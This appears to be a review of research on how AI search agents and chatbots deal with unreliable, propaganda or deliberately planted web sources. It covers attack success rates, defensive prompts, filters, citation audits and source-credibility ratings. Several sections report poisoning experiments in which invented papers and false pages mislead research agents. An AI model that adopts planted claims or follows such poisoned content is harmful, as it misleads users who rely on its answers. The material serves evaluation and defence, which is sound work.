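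The same researchers also tested agents that search the scholarly literature by following references from paper to paper. They added invented papers to a network of 9,878 real ones and counted the runs in which an agent opened one. The 2024 models opened imitations of prestigious-journal papers in 55.4% of runs and crude fakes in 26.4%. Llama 3 opened very few, but only because it rarely followed references at all. These figures mostly measure wasted effort, since an agent can open a paper without believing it. An agent's resistance to false passages didn't predict whether it would avoid the invented papers.

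### Warnings and filters

Chen and colleagues tried a defensive prompt on three of the more vulnerable models. The prompt ranked types of evidence by strength, required two or three independent sources for a claim, and instructed the model to treat all web content as potentially hostile. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

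The prompt did not protect Gemini 3 Flash from citation chains, which succeeded in 65.9% of cases without it and 68.2% with it. A rule that asks for several independent sources offers little protection against pages that appear to be independent. The surrounding software can also make a model more vulnerable. Running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw with nearly standard settings raised the success rate of forged authority from 27.3% to 59.1%, although it lowered the rate for the other two models. Developers therefore need to test the model and the software together.

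In Dong and colleagues' tests, removing suspicious pages before the model read them worked better than warning it that some websites might be unreliable. The warning had little effect, while using GPT-4.1 mini as a filter roughly halved the attack success rate, even though it caught only 44.2% of the planted pages. When GPT-4.1 mini answered questions itself, the same kind of page usually misled it, so it could recognise some false pages when asked to but did not check for them on its own.

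Zhu and colleagues found a starker example of the same gap. Before the experiment, all three of their models identified every false document as misleading when asked to check it with a search engine. The same models then adopted the false conclusions in more than half of their reports.

In one of the systems, the rate was between 60% and 76%, depending on the model. Asking for verification throughout the research reduced it to between 37% and 57%, and having a second agent check the finished report reduced it to between 20% and 58%. Combining the two defences worked best for two of the models, but for Intern-S1-Pro the combination (62%) was slightly worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same results as the first, including the false documents, so it could find apparent confirmation for the claim it was checking.

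## How do deployed chatbots handle doubtful sources?

In the experiments with planted pages, researchers controlled what the model read. Most people use finished products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers shown above search results). Outsiders can't see how these products choose their evidence, so auditors examine the answers and citations.

An audit can check which sources a chatbot cites, whether the cited pages support its statements, and whether its answers are true. An answer can cite a reputable source and still be unsupported and false. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test by the American public broadcaster NPR, Meta AI attributed a story about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point. The story came from a video imitating the magazine, which had never run it.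 Because Le Point is an established publisher, an audit that rated only publishers would have counted the source as reliable.

### Which sources do they cite?

*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put 100 questions to Google search, three AI search tools and eight language models with web search, then graded the 3,996 pages they returned or cited. It scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, layout, and the standing of its author, owner and domain. GPT-5 had the highest overall score and led on six measures. Perplexity's Sonar Pro was among the weakest, partly because it cited less neutral pages (3.62 for neutrality, compared with 4.55 for GPT-5). The search tool can matter more than the model's reasoning. In a test of DeepSeek models, one without reasoning did better with a good search tool than a reasoning model did with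 a poorer one.

A language model, Qwen-Plus, did the grading. On 45 pages that two graduate students had also graded, its scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the measure. The examples in its prompt seem to have come from the same pages, so its errors on new pages may be larger. One of the researchers works for GenseeAI, whose search tool came third. The overall score also includes layout and freshness, so a product could raise its score by citing tidy, recent pages that are no more truthful.

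A larger comparison found that AI search engines cite different sources from traditional ones, but do not outperform them on credibility, political neutrality or security. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The AI engines cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while Google and Bing returned 10.3. Of all the domains that appeared, 37% came only from the AI engines. The credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers news sites, so the credibility result is weak evidence about other kinds of page. Grok 3 cited nothing in 82% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 38%, though newer models have since replaced both.

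Two studies seem to disagree about whether Google's AI Overviews cite better sources than ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) scored the sites cited in 7,583 overviews of trending searches, collected in March and April 2026, using combined expert ratings compiled by Lin and colleagues. The overviews' sources averaged 0.728 out of 1, compared with 0.618 for all the links on the first page of results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined overviews for 3,611 health questions, collected in September 2026, and found that the cited pages did slightly worse than ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria. The overviews relied more than ordinary results on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and government bodies.

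Much of the contradiction disappears when both studies use the same comparison. Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with only the top five results. When Xu and colleagues did the same, the overviews scored slightly below the top five results (0.734 to 0.740) and further below the top result alone (0.740 to 0.777). Half the links on the full first page led to social media and similar platforms, which lowered the page's average. AI Overviews therefore cite better sites than the full first page does, but not better than the few results people usually read.

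Reddit Answers writes answers from discussions on Reddit, so it has to choose between comments rather than publishers. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, submitted 10,000 questions to it three times each. Within a discussion, it strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, and it preferred formal, directive language to accounts of personal experience. Prominence is a doubtful sign of accuracy, since early votes attract more votes. The final answers also used far fewer first-person words than the comments they drew on, which makes it harder for readers to recognise when advice is one person's experience.

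### Do the cited pages support the statements?

Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used Grok 4.1 Fast to compare each claim with the text of the pages its overview cited. Grok classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. This total includes 7.0% that no cited page mentioned, 2.7% that a cited page contradicted, and 1.4% on which the cited pages disagreed with one another.

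The true rate may be lower, because the researchers did not collect social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the measured rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the measured rate, because the cited pages had often changed before the researchers downloaded them.

Agnoli and colleagues found far less support when they checked 12,175 cited statements with HallOumi, a small model that judges whether a document supports a statement. It judged only 47.1% of them to be supported. For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Of all the statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

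Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, ran another test for the New York Times, with 4,326 searches based on short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked pages failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and 56% after Google switched to Gemini 3, although accuracy rose over the same period. Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder.

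| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues | Oumi, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Health questions | Short factual questions |
| Collected | March–April 2026 | September 2026 | February 2026 |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi | HallOumi |
| What the percentage counts | Single claims | Cited statements | Whole correct answers |
| Not fully supported | 11.0% | 52.9% | 56% |

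The first and last figures are closer than they look, because one is measured per claim and the other per answer. Xu and colleagues' overviews contained about 13 claims each, so even a low error rate per claim affects many answers. Only 41.9% of their overviews had support for every claim, so the other 58.1% would be unsupported if counted by answer, as Oumi did.

Agnoli and colleagues' figure is harder to reconcile with the 11%, because both studies count statements. Health was Xu and colleagues' best category, with support for 94.8% of claims, so the subject can't explain the difference. Agnoli and colleagues' questions were longer and harder, but HallOumi accepted only 52.2% of statements even for their least complex questions. The rules for matching statements with pages probably matter more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues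 seem to have required it from a page attached to that particular statement. The right link after the wrong sentence would therefore count as support only under Xu and colleagues' rule. Differences between the checkers may explain the rest of the gap.

### How much of the figure comes from the checker?

In a made-up example, two automatic checkers examine the same 1,000 claims from one product. The first flags 290 claims as unsupported and the second flags 110, including 90 that the first also flagged. Their agreement is weak, with a kappa of about 0.35. An audit that used only the first checker would report that 29% of claims lacked support, while one that used only the second would report 11%. Because the claims are the same, the whole difference of 18 percentage points comes from the checkers.

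Human checks suggest that "unsupported" labels are less reliable than "supported" ones. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from VeriScore, a checker that uses web evidence, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. If a checker with those rates labelled 20% of a product's claims "unsupported", about 15% of the claims would actually be unsupported (0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.03).

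Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how often the checker makes each kind. Let s be the share of supported statements that the checker accepts, and f the share of unsupported statements that it wrongly accepts. If it accepts a share p of all statements, the true share with support is

t = (p − f)/(s − f)

Agnoli and colleagues had people label 100 statements, and the labellers judged that the cited pages supported 67 of them. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67 (76.1%) and 3 of the other 33 (9.1%). Correcting for these error rates raises the estimated share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7% ((0.471 − 0.091) / (0.761 − 0.091) = 0.567). Because only 100 statements were labelled, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

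A percentage for unsupported claims therefore means little without the checker's error rates. Comparisons that use the same checker are more dependable, because many of its errors should affect both sides. Oumi's finding that support got worse between two versions of Gemini is thus more convincing than its figure of 56%. Even this comparison could mislead if the newer model paraphrases its sources more and the checker has trouble with paraphrase.

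### Are the answers true?

Whether sources support a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true, at least for health questions. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy, and most of the lost points were for missing content. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named at least one specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim.

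The share of supported statements had practically no relation to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.01. Overviews without citations also scored about as well as those with citations on accuracy and completeness combined (40.4% and 39.2%). Gemini may often answer from memory, as the models in the evidence-deletion experiments seemed to do, or it may write the answer first and find links afterwards. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not test Gemini without search.

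NPR tested accuracy more directly, with claims known to be false. It worked with NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sources and tests AI products, and so has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need better information. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they asked six chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines all 30 questions.

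In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), chatbots debunked propaganda narratives about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%). Search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results (15%). AI summaries above the search results debunked most of the narratives but did worse than the links below them. Google's summaries usually succeeded, while Bing's usually failed. The figures for individual products are rough because there were only 62 summaries, and Bing showed one for fewer than half of the questions.

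Search engines faced a somewhat easier test than chatbots. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass, whereas a chatbot had to use its sources well. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive, though part of it may be due to the inclusion of Russia's Yandex among the four search engines.

NPR found that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did, so the chatbots' advantage did not come from avoiding propaganda sites. It may come partly from commenting on such sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to originate from Chinese state media. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk the narrative. These sources may have misled it,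 or there may have been little else on those subjects.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported worse results in the same week. Several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published articles on them. This is compatible with NPR's result, because products that debunk three quarters of false narratives still fail often. Full Fact's questions also covered AI-generated images, which a chatbot can't always check by finding a news report. The failures after publication matter most here because they show that chatbots can answer wrongly even when a correction is available.

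### Writing fact-checks on X

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field trial of an AI system that writes Community Notes on the social network X. Community Notes are short corrections, with sources, that users attach to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X publishes those that win approval from people who usually disagree. The researchers built their system to search the web and X, decide whether there is enough evidence, and write a note. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it posted 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. The researchers compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

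A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". After adjusting for differences between notes and between raters, Li and Bakker found that politically neutral raters scored the model's notes 0.098 higher than human-written ones. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning raters (0.095) but only 0.012 among right-leaning ones. The model did especially well on posts about health and conspiracy theories, but had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

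Even so, X published only 13.1% of the model's notes, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Timing probably explains much of the gap. The system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings, and X's formula penalises notes with few ratings. The researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. The difference in the share that would have been published was not statistically significant.

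Raters can also tag what they like or dislike about a note, and their tags suggest that they found the model's sources better and its language more neutral. This is encouraging, but raters may not have opened the links, and nobody compared the cited pages with an expert standard. The ratings also measure helpfulness rather than accuracy, although requiring agreement across political divides should filter out some partisan errors. The system could decline to write a note when the evidence was weak, which most chatbot audits would count as a failure.

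### Why audits disagree

An audit's failure rate can change several-fold depending on how it counts answers that are neither right nor wrong. The chatbots in NPR's audit failed 6.7% of the time counting only complete failures, but roughly 25% counting muddled answers too. Refusals cause a similar problem. NewsGuard's *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which is unhelpful but less harmful than repeating the falsehood.

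Results also depend on which questions an audit asks and in what language. Abu-Fadel describes a separate study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed. Audits based on published fact-checks may therefore overestimate how well chatbots handle new rumours. Google, however, objected that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. In another NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), 11 AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

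Audits also go out of date quickly. NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) found that leading models spread false claims 35% of the time in August 2025. The lower figures from 2026 may reflect better products, but those audits tested different claims. Companies can also fix the answers to tested questions without fixing anything else. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, so it would score better if the test were repeated.

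Some differences between answers are due to chance. When Goyal and colleagues repeated their Reddit questions about five hours apart, only 41.8% of answer pairs for large communities and 24.6% for small ones used identical sources. When the sources were the same, the text was usually almost identical, so most of the variation came from the search. NPR recorded only one answer from each chatbot to each of its 30 questions, so a different result on one question would change a chatbot's score by 3.3 percentage points, half the chatbots' average failure rate.

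## Does telling a model about its sources improve its verdicts?

A claim checker can look up a publisher in a ratings database or on the web and pass the result to the model. Ge and colleagues ran the main test of this approach. With the same prompt, a background note about each source raised macro-F1 by only about one point on average, and using credibility ratings to rank the passages lowered it.

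### Claims with conflicting search results

Ge and colleagues started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, most of them from FactCheckQA and the rest from AVeriTeC. They searched Google for each claim in September 2024 and had GPT-4 label the top ten pages. For 611 claims, GPT-4 found at least one page that supported the claim and at least one that refuted it. Human annotators then read one page of each kind and confirmed the conflict for 287 of these claims. A program that always answered "no" would be right on 79.5% of the 611 claims and 82.2% of the 287.

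The annotators also rated each source's credibility on a five-point scale. They rated about 96% of mainstream news sources neutral or better, although Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) considers roughly 30% of them unreliable. They trusted 69.8% of the sources that MBFC had flagged. The comparison probably exaggerates their mistakes, because 37% of their ratings for mainstream news were "neutral", which the researchers seem to count as trust. The annotators had also read only one article from each source, while MBFC rates the whole outlet. Even so, a reader's impression of a familiar news site is a poor substitute for looking up its rating.

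Researchers have since used CONFACT to test other systems. *CoVer* (2026), for example, uses it as its main test of whether a system can resolve conflicting evidence.

### Three places to add source information

Three small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2 and Mistral) answered each question from five passages. Ge and colleagues first tried four methods that use no source information:

- The model answers directly.
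- The model answers from each passage separately, and the majority wins.
- The prompt warns that some passages may contain wrong information and tells the model to ignore them.
- The model reasons step by step about any contradictions before it answers.

They then added information from MBFC at three stages. Filtering removes pages from weak sources before the system selects its passages. Weighting keeps every page but adds credibility to the ranking score, either as a number between 0 and 1 or rounded to 0 or 1. A background note describes the publisher's ownership, bias and failed fact-checks, and appears next to the passage when the model answers. The researchers combined the notes with three of the four prompts. They also tried a two-stage version, in which the model answers from each passage and then resolves disagreements among its answers.

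The table gives macro-F1 for both sets of claims.

| Method | Llama, 611 claims | Qwen, 611 | Mistral, 611 | Llama, 287 claims | Qwen, 287 | Mistral, 287 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 44.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Direct answer | 66.1 | 46.0 | 70.8 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Majority vote | 46.0 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Warning about wrong passages | 63.3 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 57.9 | 70.0 | 71.2 |
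| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.5 | 67.7 | 71.5 | 65.5 | 64.3 | 68.0 |
| Weak sources removed | 66.3 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Ranking weighted, full scores | 62.8 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Ranking weighted, rounded scores | 63.6 | 64.6 | 67.7 | 62.9 | 61.5 | 66.0 |
| Notes, direct answer | 68.0 | 70.5 | 73.1 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| Notes and warning | 64.6 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 58.3 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
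| Notes and step-by-step reasoning | 68.3 | 67.8 | 73.9 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| Notes, two-stage answer | 68.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 63.1 | 64.8 |

Qwen's macro-F1 of 46.0 for direct answers looks like a misprint, because removing weak sources gave the same accuracy (78.4%) with a macro-F1 of 69.9.

Mistral did best on both sets when it had notes and reasoned step by step. On the larger set, it scored 2.4 points more than its best result without notes, and on the smaller set, 1.3 points more. Comparing the same prompt with and without notes is a fairer measure of their effect. Excluding the apparent misprint, the table has 17 such comparisons. Notes helped in 13 of them, and the average gain was 0.9 points.

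The effect of the notes also depended on the prompt. Notes added 1.8 points on average to direct answers and step-by-step reasoning, but took away 0.7 points when the prompt also warned about wrong passages. Such a warning may make a model suspicious of good evidence too. In a related experiment, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that prompts to check a source's statistics lowered some models' trust in both impossible and valid figures.

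Ge and colleagues describe a larger benefit, a ten-point rise in F1 for Llama, but no matched pair of prompts in their results shows it. Llama's best score with any source information was 69.3, compared with 68.5 for step-by-step reasoning alone. Reasoning also produced most of Llama's gain in accuracy, from 71.4% to 77.6% on the larger set. Adding notes brought it to 78.1%. GPT-4o mini improved from 78.2% to 79.1%, or about five more correct answers out of 611.

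No method clearly beat the "no" program on accuracy. The best results were 80.7% on the larger set and 82.9% on the smaller one. The models' much higher macro-F1 shows that they recognise some true claims, but they also accept some false ones, which lowers their accuracy.

Removing weak sources made almost no difference, and weighting gave worse results than direct answers for every model. Ge and colleagues suggest that a credible page may not contain the evidence that settles the claim, and that reducing a detailed description to one number discards useful information. Notes also have a drawback, because they make the prompt longer. When the researchers supplied ten passages with notes instead of five, Qwen's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 72.5% to 57.1% on the smaller set. Newer models handle long texts better, so they might gain more from notes than these three did.

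### How a weighted score can go wrong

The weighted ranking uses this formula:

score = relevance + β × credibility

The number β sets how much credibility counts. Suppose page A has a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.2, while page B has a relevance of 0.6 and a credibility of 0.9. Page A is 0.3 ahead on relevance and 0.7 behind on credibility, so the two tie when β is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The last column shows what happens if the system wrongly gives page B a credibility of 0.4.

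| β | Page A | Page B | Page B, wrongly rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

With the wrong rating, page B scores below page A at all three settings. An error in credibility changes the score by β times the error, so bad ratings distort the score more when credibility has more weight. Ge and colleagues used a β of 0.8, at which the rating error lowers page B's score by 0.40, more than page A's lead on relevance. The rounded version instead exaggerates small differences near its threshold of 0.3, so a site rated 0.29 counts as 0 and a site rated 0.31 counts as 1.

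Such errors are likely when a model supplies the ratings. The researchers' own method of sorting outlets into low, medium and high credibility was right about 70% of the time. A wrong description can also mislead a model that reads notes. When Llama was asked whether the UK's deficit had come down under the Conservatives, a model-written note described the website Tax Research UK as highly reliable. Llama followed that site instead of the fact-checking charity Full Fact, which had the right answer.

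*RAVE* (Li and Zubiaga, 2025) uses a similar score for an earlier step in fact-checking, deciding whether a statement can be checked at all. It scores each page as 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × credibility, which ranks pages in the same order as a β of 0.67. Page B would therefore rank above page A, with a score of 0.72 to 0.62.

RAVE's credibility ratings are rough scores from 0.4 to 1.0 based on the type of site. Wikipedia, Reuters and the BBC rate highest, and .org addresses rate above .com ones. The category for established news outlets lists the words "news", "times", "post" and "journal". If the program only looks for these words in the address, it would treat naturalnews.com as established news, although MBFC describes Natural News as a conspiracy and pseudoscience site.

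RAVE used GPT-4o and three search snippets per statement. On tweets about COVID-19, its F1 was 85.7, compared with 84.2 for the tweet alone. But using the first three snippets in the search engine's order also gave 85.7. RAVE's accuracy was 0.4 points higher than this simpler method's, apparently a difference of one tweet. On sentences from political debates, RAVE scored 69.5, compared with 69.3 for random snippets. The snippets therefore seem to have helped more than RAVE's scoring did.

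### Background checks written by a model

MBFC has no report on many sites, so a model may have to write the note itself. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposed a way to do this. GPT-3.5 first lists what it knows about an outlet, such as its owner, funding, political bias and failed fact-checks. The program then runs seven Google searches about the outlet, and a smaller model extracts short answers from up to 30 results per search. GPT-3.5 adds these answers to the note one at a time.

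To measure the notes' quality, Schlichtkrull broke MBFC's reports into individual facts and counted how many the notes reproduced. The notes contained 22.7% of the facts when GPT-3.5 relied on memory and 26.1% with the searches, and contradicted about 6% in both cases. The measure is imperfect, since MBFC's reports scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves, and many of the missing facts were names, such as the editor's. Some omissions were more serious, such as three failed fact-checks missing from ten notes that Schlichtkrull examined by hand.

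More recent models have not done much better. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) tested eight models on 200 outlets. Given access to 21,921 web pages, including pages cited in MBFC's reports, the models reproduced between 24.6% and 29.9% of the facts. GPT-5 mini reproduced 27.8%, less than the older GPT-4o mini, but it contradicted MBFC least often (5.5%).

The notes were least informative about local newspapers. Two of the researchers rated a sample of notes from 0 to 3 for how much they revealed about a source's credibility, and 71% of those on local outlets scored 1 or less. Mistral's note on *The Jackson Sun* said that the paper, like many local newspapers, aimed for balance but might have editorial leanings. It also said there was no public record of failed fact-checks. A model might take this as praise, but it could simply mean that nobody had checked.

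People seem to prefer answers that use notes about a source's publisher. Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer questions on disputed subjects from one web page at a time, with and without such a note. Eleven researchers compared the answers and preferred the version with the note in 165 of 220 cases and the version without it in 26. They also rated the answers with notes as less misleading (1.57 against 2.58 on a five-point scale). But GPT-4 was never given the conflicting page, so the note was its only warning. The ratings also measured how good the answers seemed, not whether they were correct.

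A note can make a decision feel easier without making it more accurate. When Schlichtkrull's participants chose between two conflicting pages, notes reduced the difficulty of deciding which to trust from 2.88 to 1.95 out of 5. Ge and colleagues measured accuracy in a similar test with four researchers and 20 claims. Participants were right 49.5% of the time without notes, 50.3% with MBFC's notes and 48.5% with model-written notes added where MBFC had none. Each participant judged only ten claims, so these differences amount to less than one answer.

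### Lateral reading

*Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, builds on research by Wineburg and McGrew, who compared how professional fact-checkers, historians and university students evaluate web pages. The historians and students tended to stay on a page and study its design, tone and references. The fact-checkers soon left it to search for information about the publisher, the author and the evidence, a practice Wineburg and McGrew called lateral reading.

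Lateral reading includes looking up the evidence for a claim as well as its publisher. In one of Zhang's examples, an opinion article in The Spectator says that Canadian wildfires have declined since 1980. A search on the author, Steve Milloy, finds long-standing financial ties to oil companies, which are a reason for caution but don't show that the claim is wrong. A search on the claim itself is much more useful for reaching a verdict, because it finds that the number of fires may have fallen while the area burned has grown.

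Zhang and colleagues organised two TREC competitions to test whether AI systems could help people read this way. In 2024, systems had to write ten questions that a careful reader should ask about a news article, and had to find documents that answered a given set of questions. They found documents fairly well, but even the strongest models had difficulty choosing good questions. The models' lists of questions were also more alike than the human experts' lists, so combining several models may add little variety.

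The 2025 competition used 30 articles. Assessors spent hours researching each one and wrote 236 questions, weighted by importance, with 551 short answers. The best system's questions covered 35.4% of the weighted total on average. Systems also had to write a report of up to 250 words on each article. Zhang's own system produced the best reports, using GPT-4.1 and searching until it judged that it had enough information. It scored 0.230 for supporting the assessors' answers and only 0.013 for contradicting them, on a scale where 1 would mean full coverage.

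The reports therefore left out a lot but rarely said anything the assessors considered wrong. Some omissions were hard to avoid because each article had about 18 expected answers. The competition measured how well the reports would inform a reader, so it is unclear whether giving them to a claim checker would improve its verdicts.

### Missing ratings

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) had reports on 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's human tests, and nine of those reports were incomplete. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) gets its credibility ratings automatically from MBFC, so it has the same gaps.

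Ge and colleagues filled the gaps with model-written descriptions. For all three models on both sets, this raised macro-F1 by 2 to 4 points when the system used weighting with full scores, but lowered it by 1 to 4 points when the system used filtering.

Weighting had probably given unrated sites little or no credit, which pushed good evidence down the list, so even a guessed rating was an improvement. Filtering had probably kept unrated sites until the model began to guess their ratings. The prompt for these guesses allowed the model to conclude that a site had low credibility if there was "virtually no information" about it, so the filter may have removed obscure but honest sites. It would be safer to label such sites "unknown" and keep their pages. Another option is to estimate a source's reliability from how often it agrees with others.

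### Reliable outlets that err and weak outlets that are right

Suppose one outlet is right about yes/no claims 95% of the time, another is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that only the first is right about a claim is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035. They therefore disagree on 32% of claims, and the weaker outlet is right in 0.035/0.320, or about 11%, of those disagreements. Trusting the stronger outlet is a good rule, but a checker that always did so would get that 11% wrong.

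The number of independent sources also matters. If three such weak outlets independently contradict the strong one, the chance that the strong one is right falls from 89% to 60%. If two of the three copied the third, the chance stays at 89%. Ge and colleagues found that Llama often sided with three weak sources against one authoritative source. This mistake is more serious when the weak sources are not independent, but a note about each publisher does not usually show whether they are.

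These exceptions are a good reason to prefer notes to filters. A filter removes a weak outlet's page even when that page has the only correct account, whereas a note lets the model read the page and weigh its evidence. Notes can also be more specific than ratings. Schlichtkrull points out that a source may be untrustworthy only on certain subjects, such as healthcare or news about one of its advertisers. A single score for the whole outlet would hide this, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their system treats a source's credibility as the same on every subject.

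### Political disputes over ratings

Techdirt, a technology blog that openly sides with NewsGuard, reports in *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) that the conservative broadcaster Newsmax objected to its low rating, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against NewsGuard, and NewsGuard sued. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeals judges later questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about how an FTC investigation and a merger settlement in the advertising industry had harmed the company.

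The dispute shows that depending on one rating company is risky. Legal or political pressure could affect the company's business, and users who distrust it may reject any verdict based on its scores. The dispute is not evidence for or against the accuracy of NewsGuard's ratings.

Giving the reasons for a rating helps somewhat. A reader who distrusts MBFC can still look up a failed fact-check that a note mentions, but can do little with a score of 0.3. Some of the problem remains, because the evidence in a note also comes from sources that someone has to trust. Schlichtkrull suggests letting users expand a background check to trace its evidence as far back as they want.

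### Ratings beside chatbot answers

On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would also show chatbot users its reliability score for each source cited by ChatGPT or Gemini, with a link to the reasons. In the company's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings. The extension shows TASS's score of 15 out of 100, with advice to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension costs $4.95 a month and has scores for more than 13,000 sites.

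The label appears after the chatbot has chosen its sources and written its answer, so it can't improve the verdict, only help the user decide whether to believe it. The label rates only the publisher, so an unsupported statement with a link to a reputable newspaper would get a high score. That score could make users trust the statement even more, since people already tend to trust answers with sources. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people felt more confident in their own answers when an AI system's responses came with sources.

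The announcement gives no evidence that the labels help people judge answers more accurately. Their reach is also limited so far, as the NewsGuard extension's Chrome Web Store page lists 40,000 users.

In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that answers only from 12,000 publishers its journalists have approved. This filter should keep out most planted pages and propaganda sites, but it could also exclude useful evidence from organisations that aren't news publishers. For example, Manchester United's website published Pogba's denial, and a list of approved news sites might not include a football club. News reports would provide the same evidence for a story that famous, but a claim about a small company or a local council may have no news coverage.

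## Can models learn which sources to trust?

A claim checker without outside ratings can compare sources with one another, which researchers call truth discovery. A site whose answers usually match those of most other sites is probably reliable, provided that most sites are honest and reach their answers separately. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) uses one test of this approach, which is to work out who wrote each book from the conflicting listings of 894 sources on AbeBooks.com.

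### Estimating reliability from agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply the idea to language models that search. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means answering from retrieved text, and their reliability-aware version is called RA-RAG. Before it answers any user, it puts the same set of questions to every source:

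1. The model answers each question from one source's documents at a time, or replies "I don't know". A smaller model compares each answer with the documents and changes unsupported answers to "I don't know".
2. The program groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a vote on each question. At first, every source has the same weight.
3. Each source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners, leaving out "I don't know".
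4. The program gives reliable sources more weight and votes again, repeating steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

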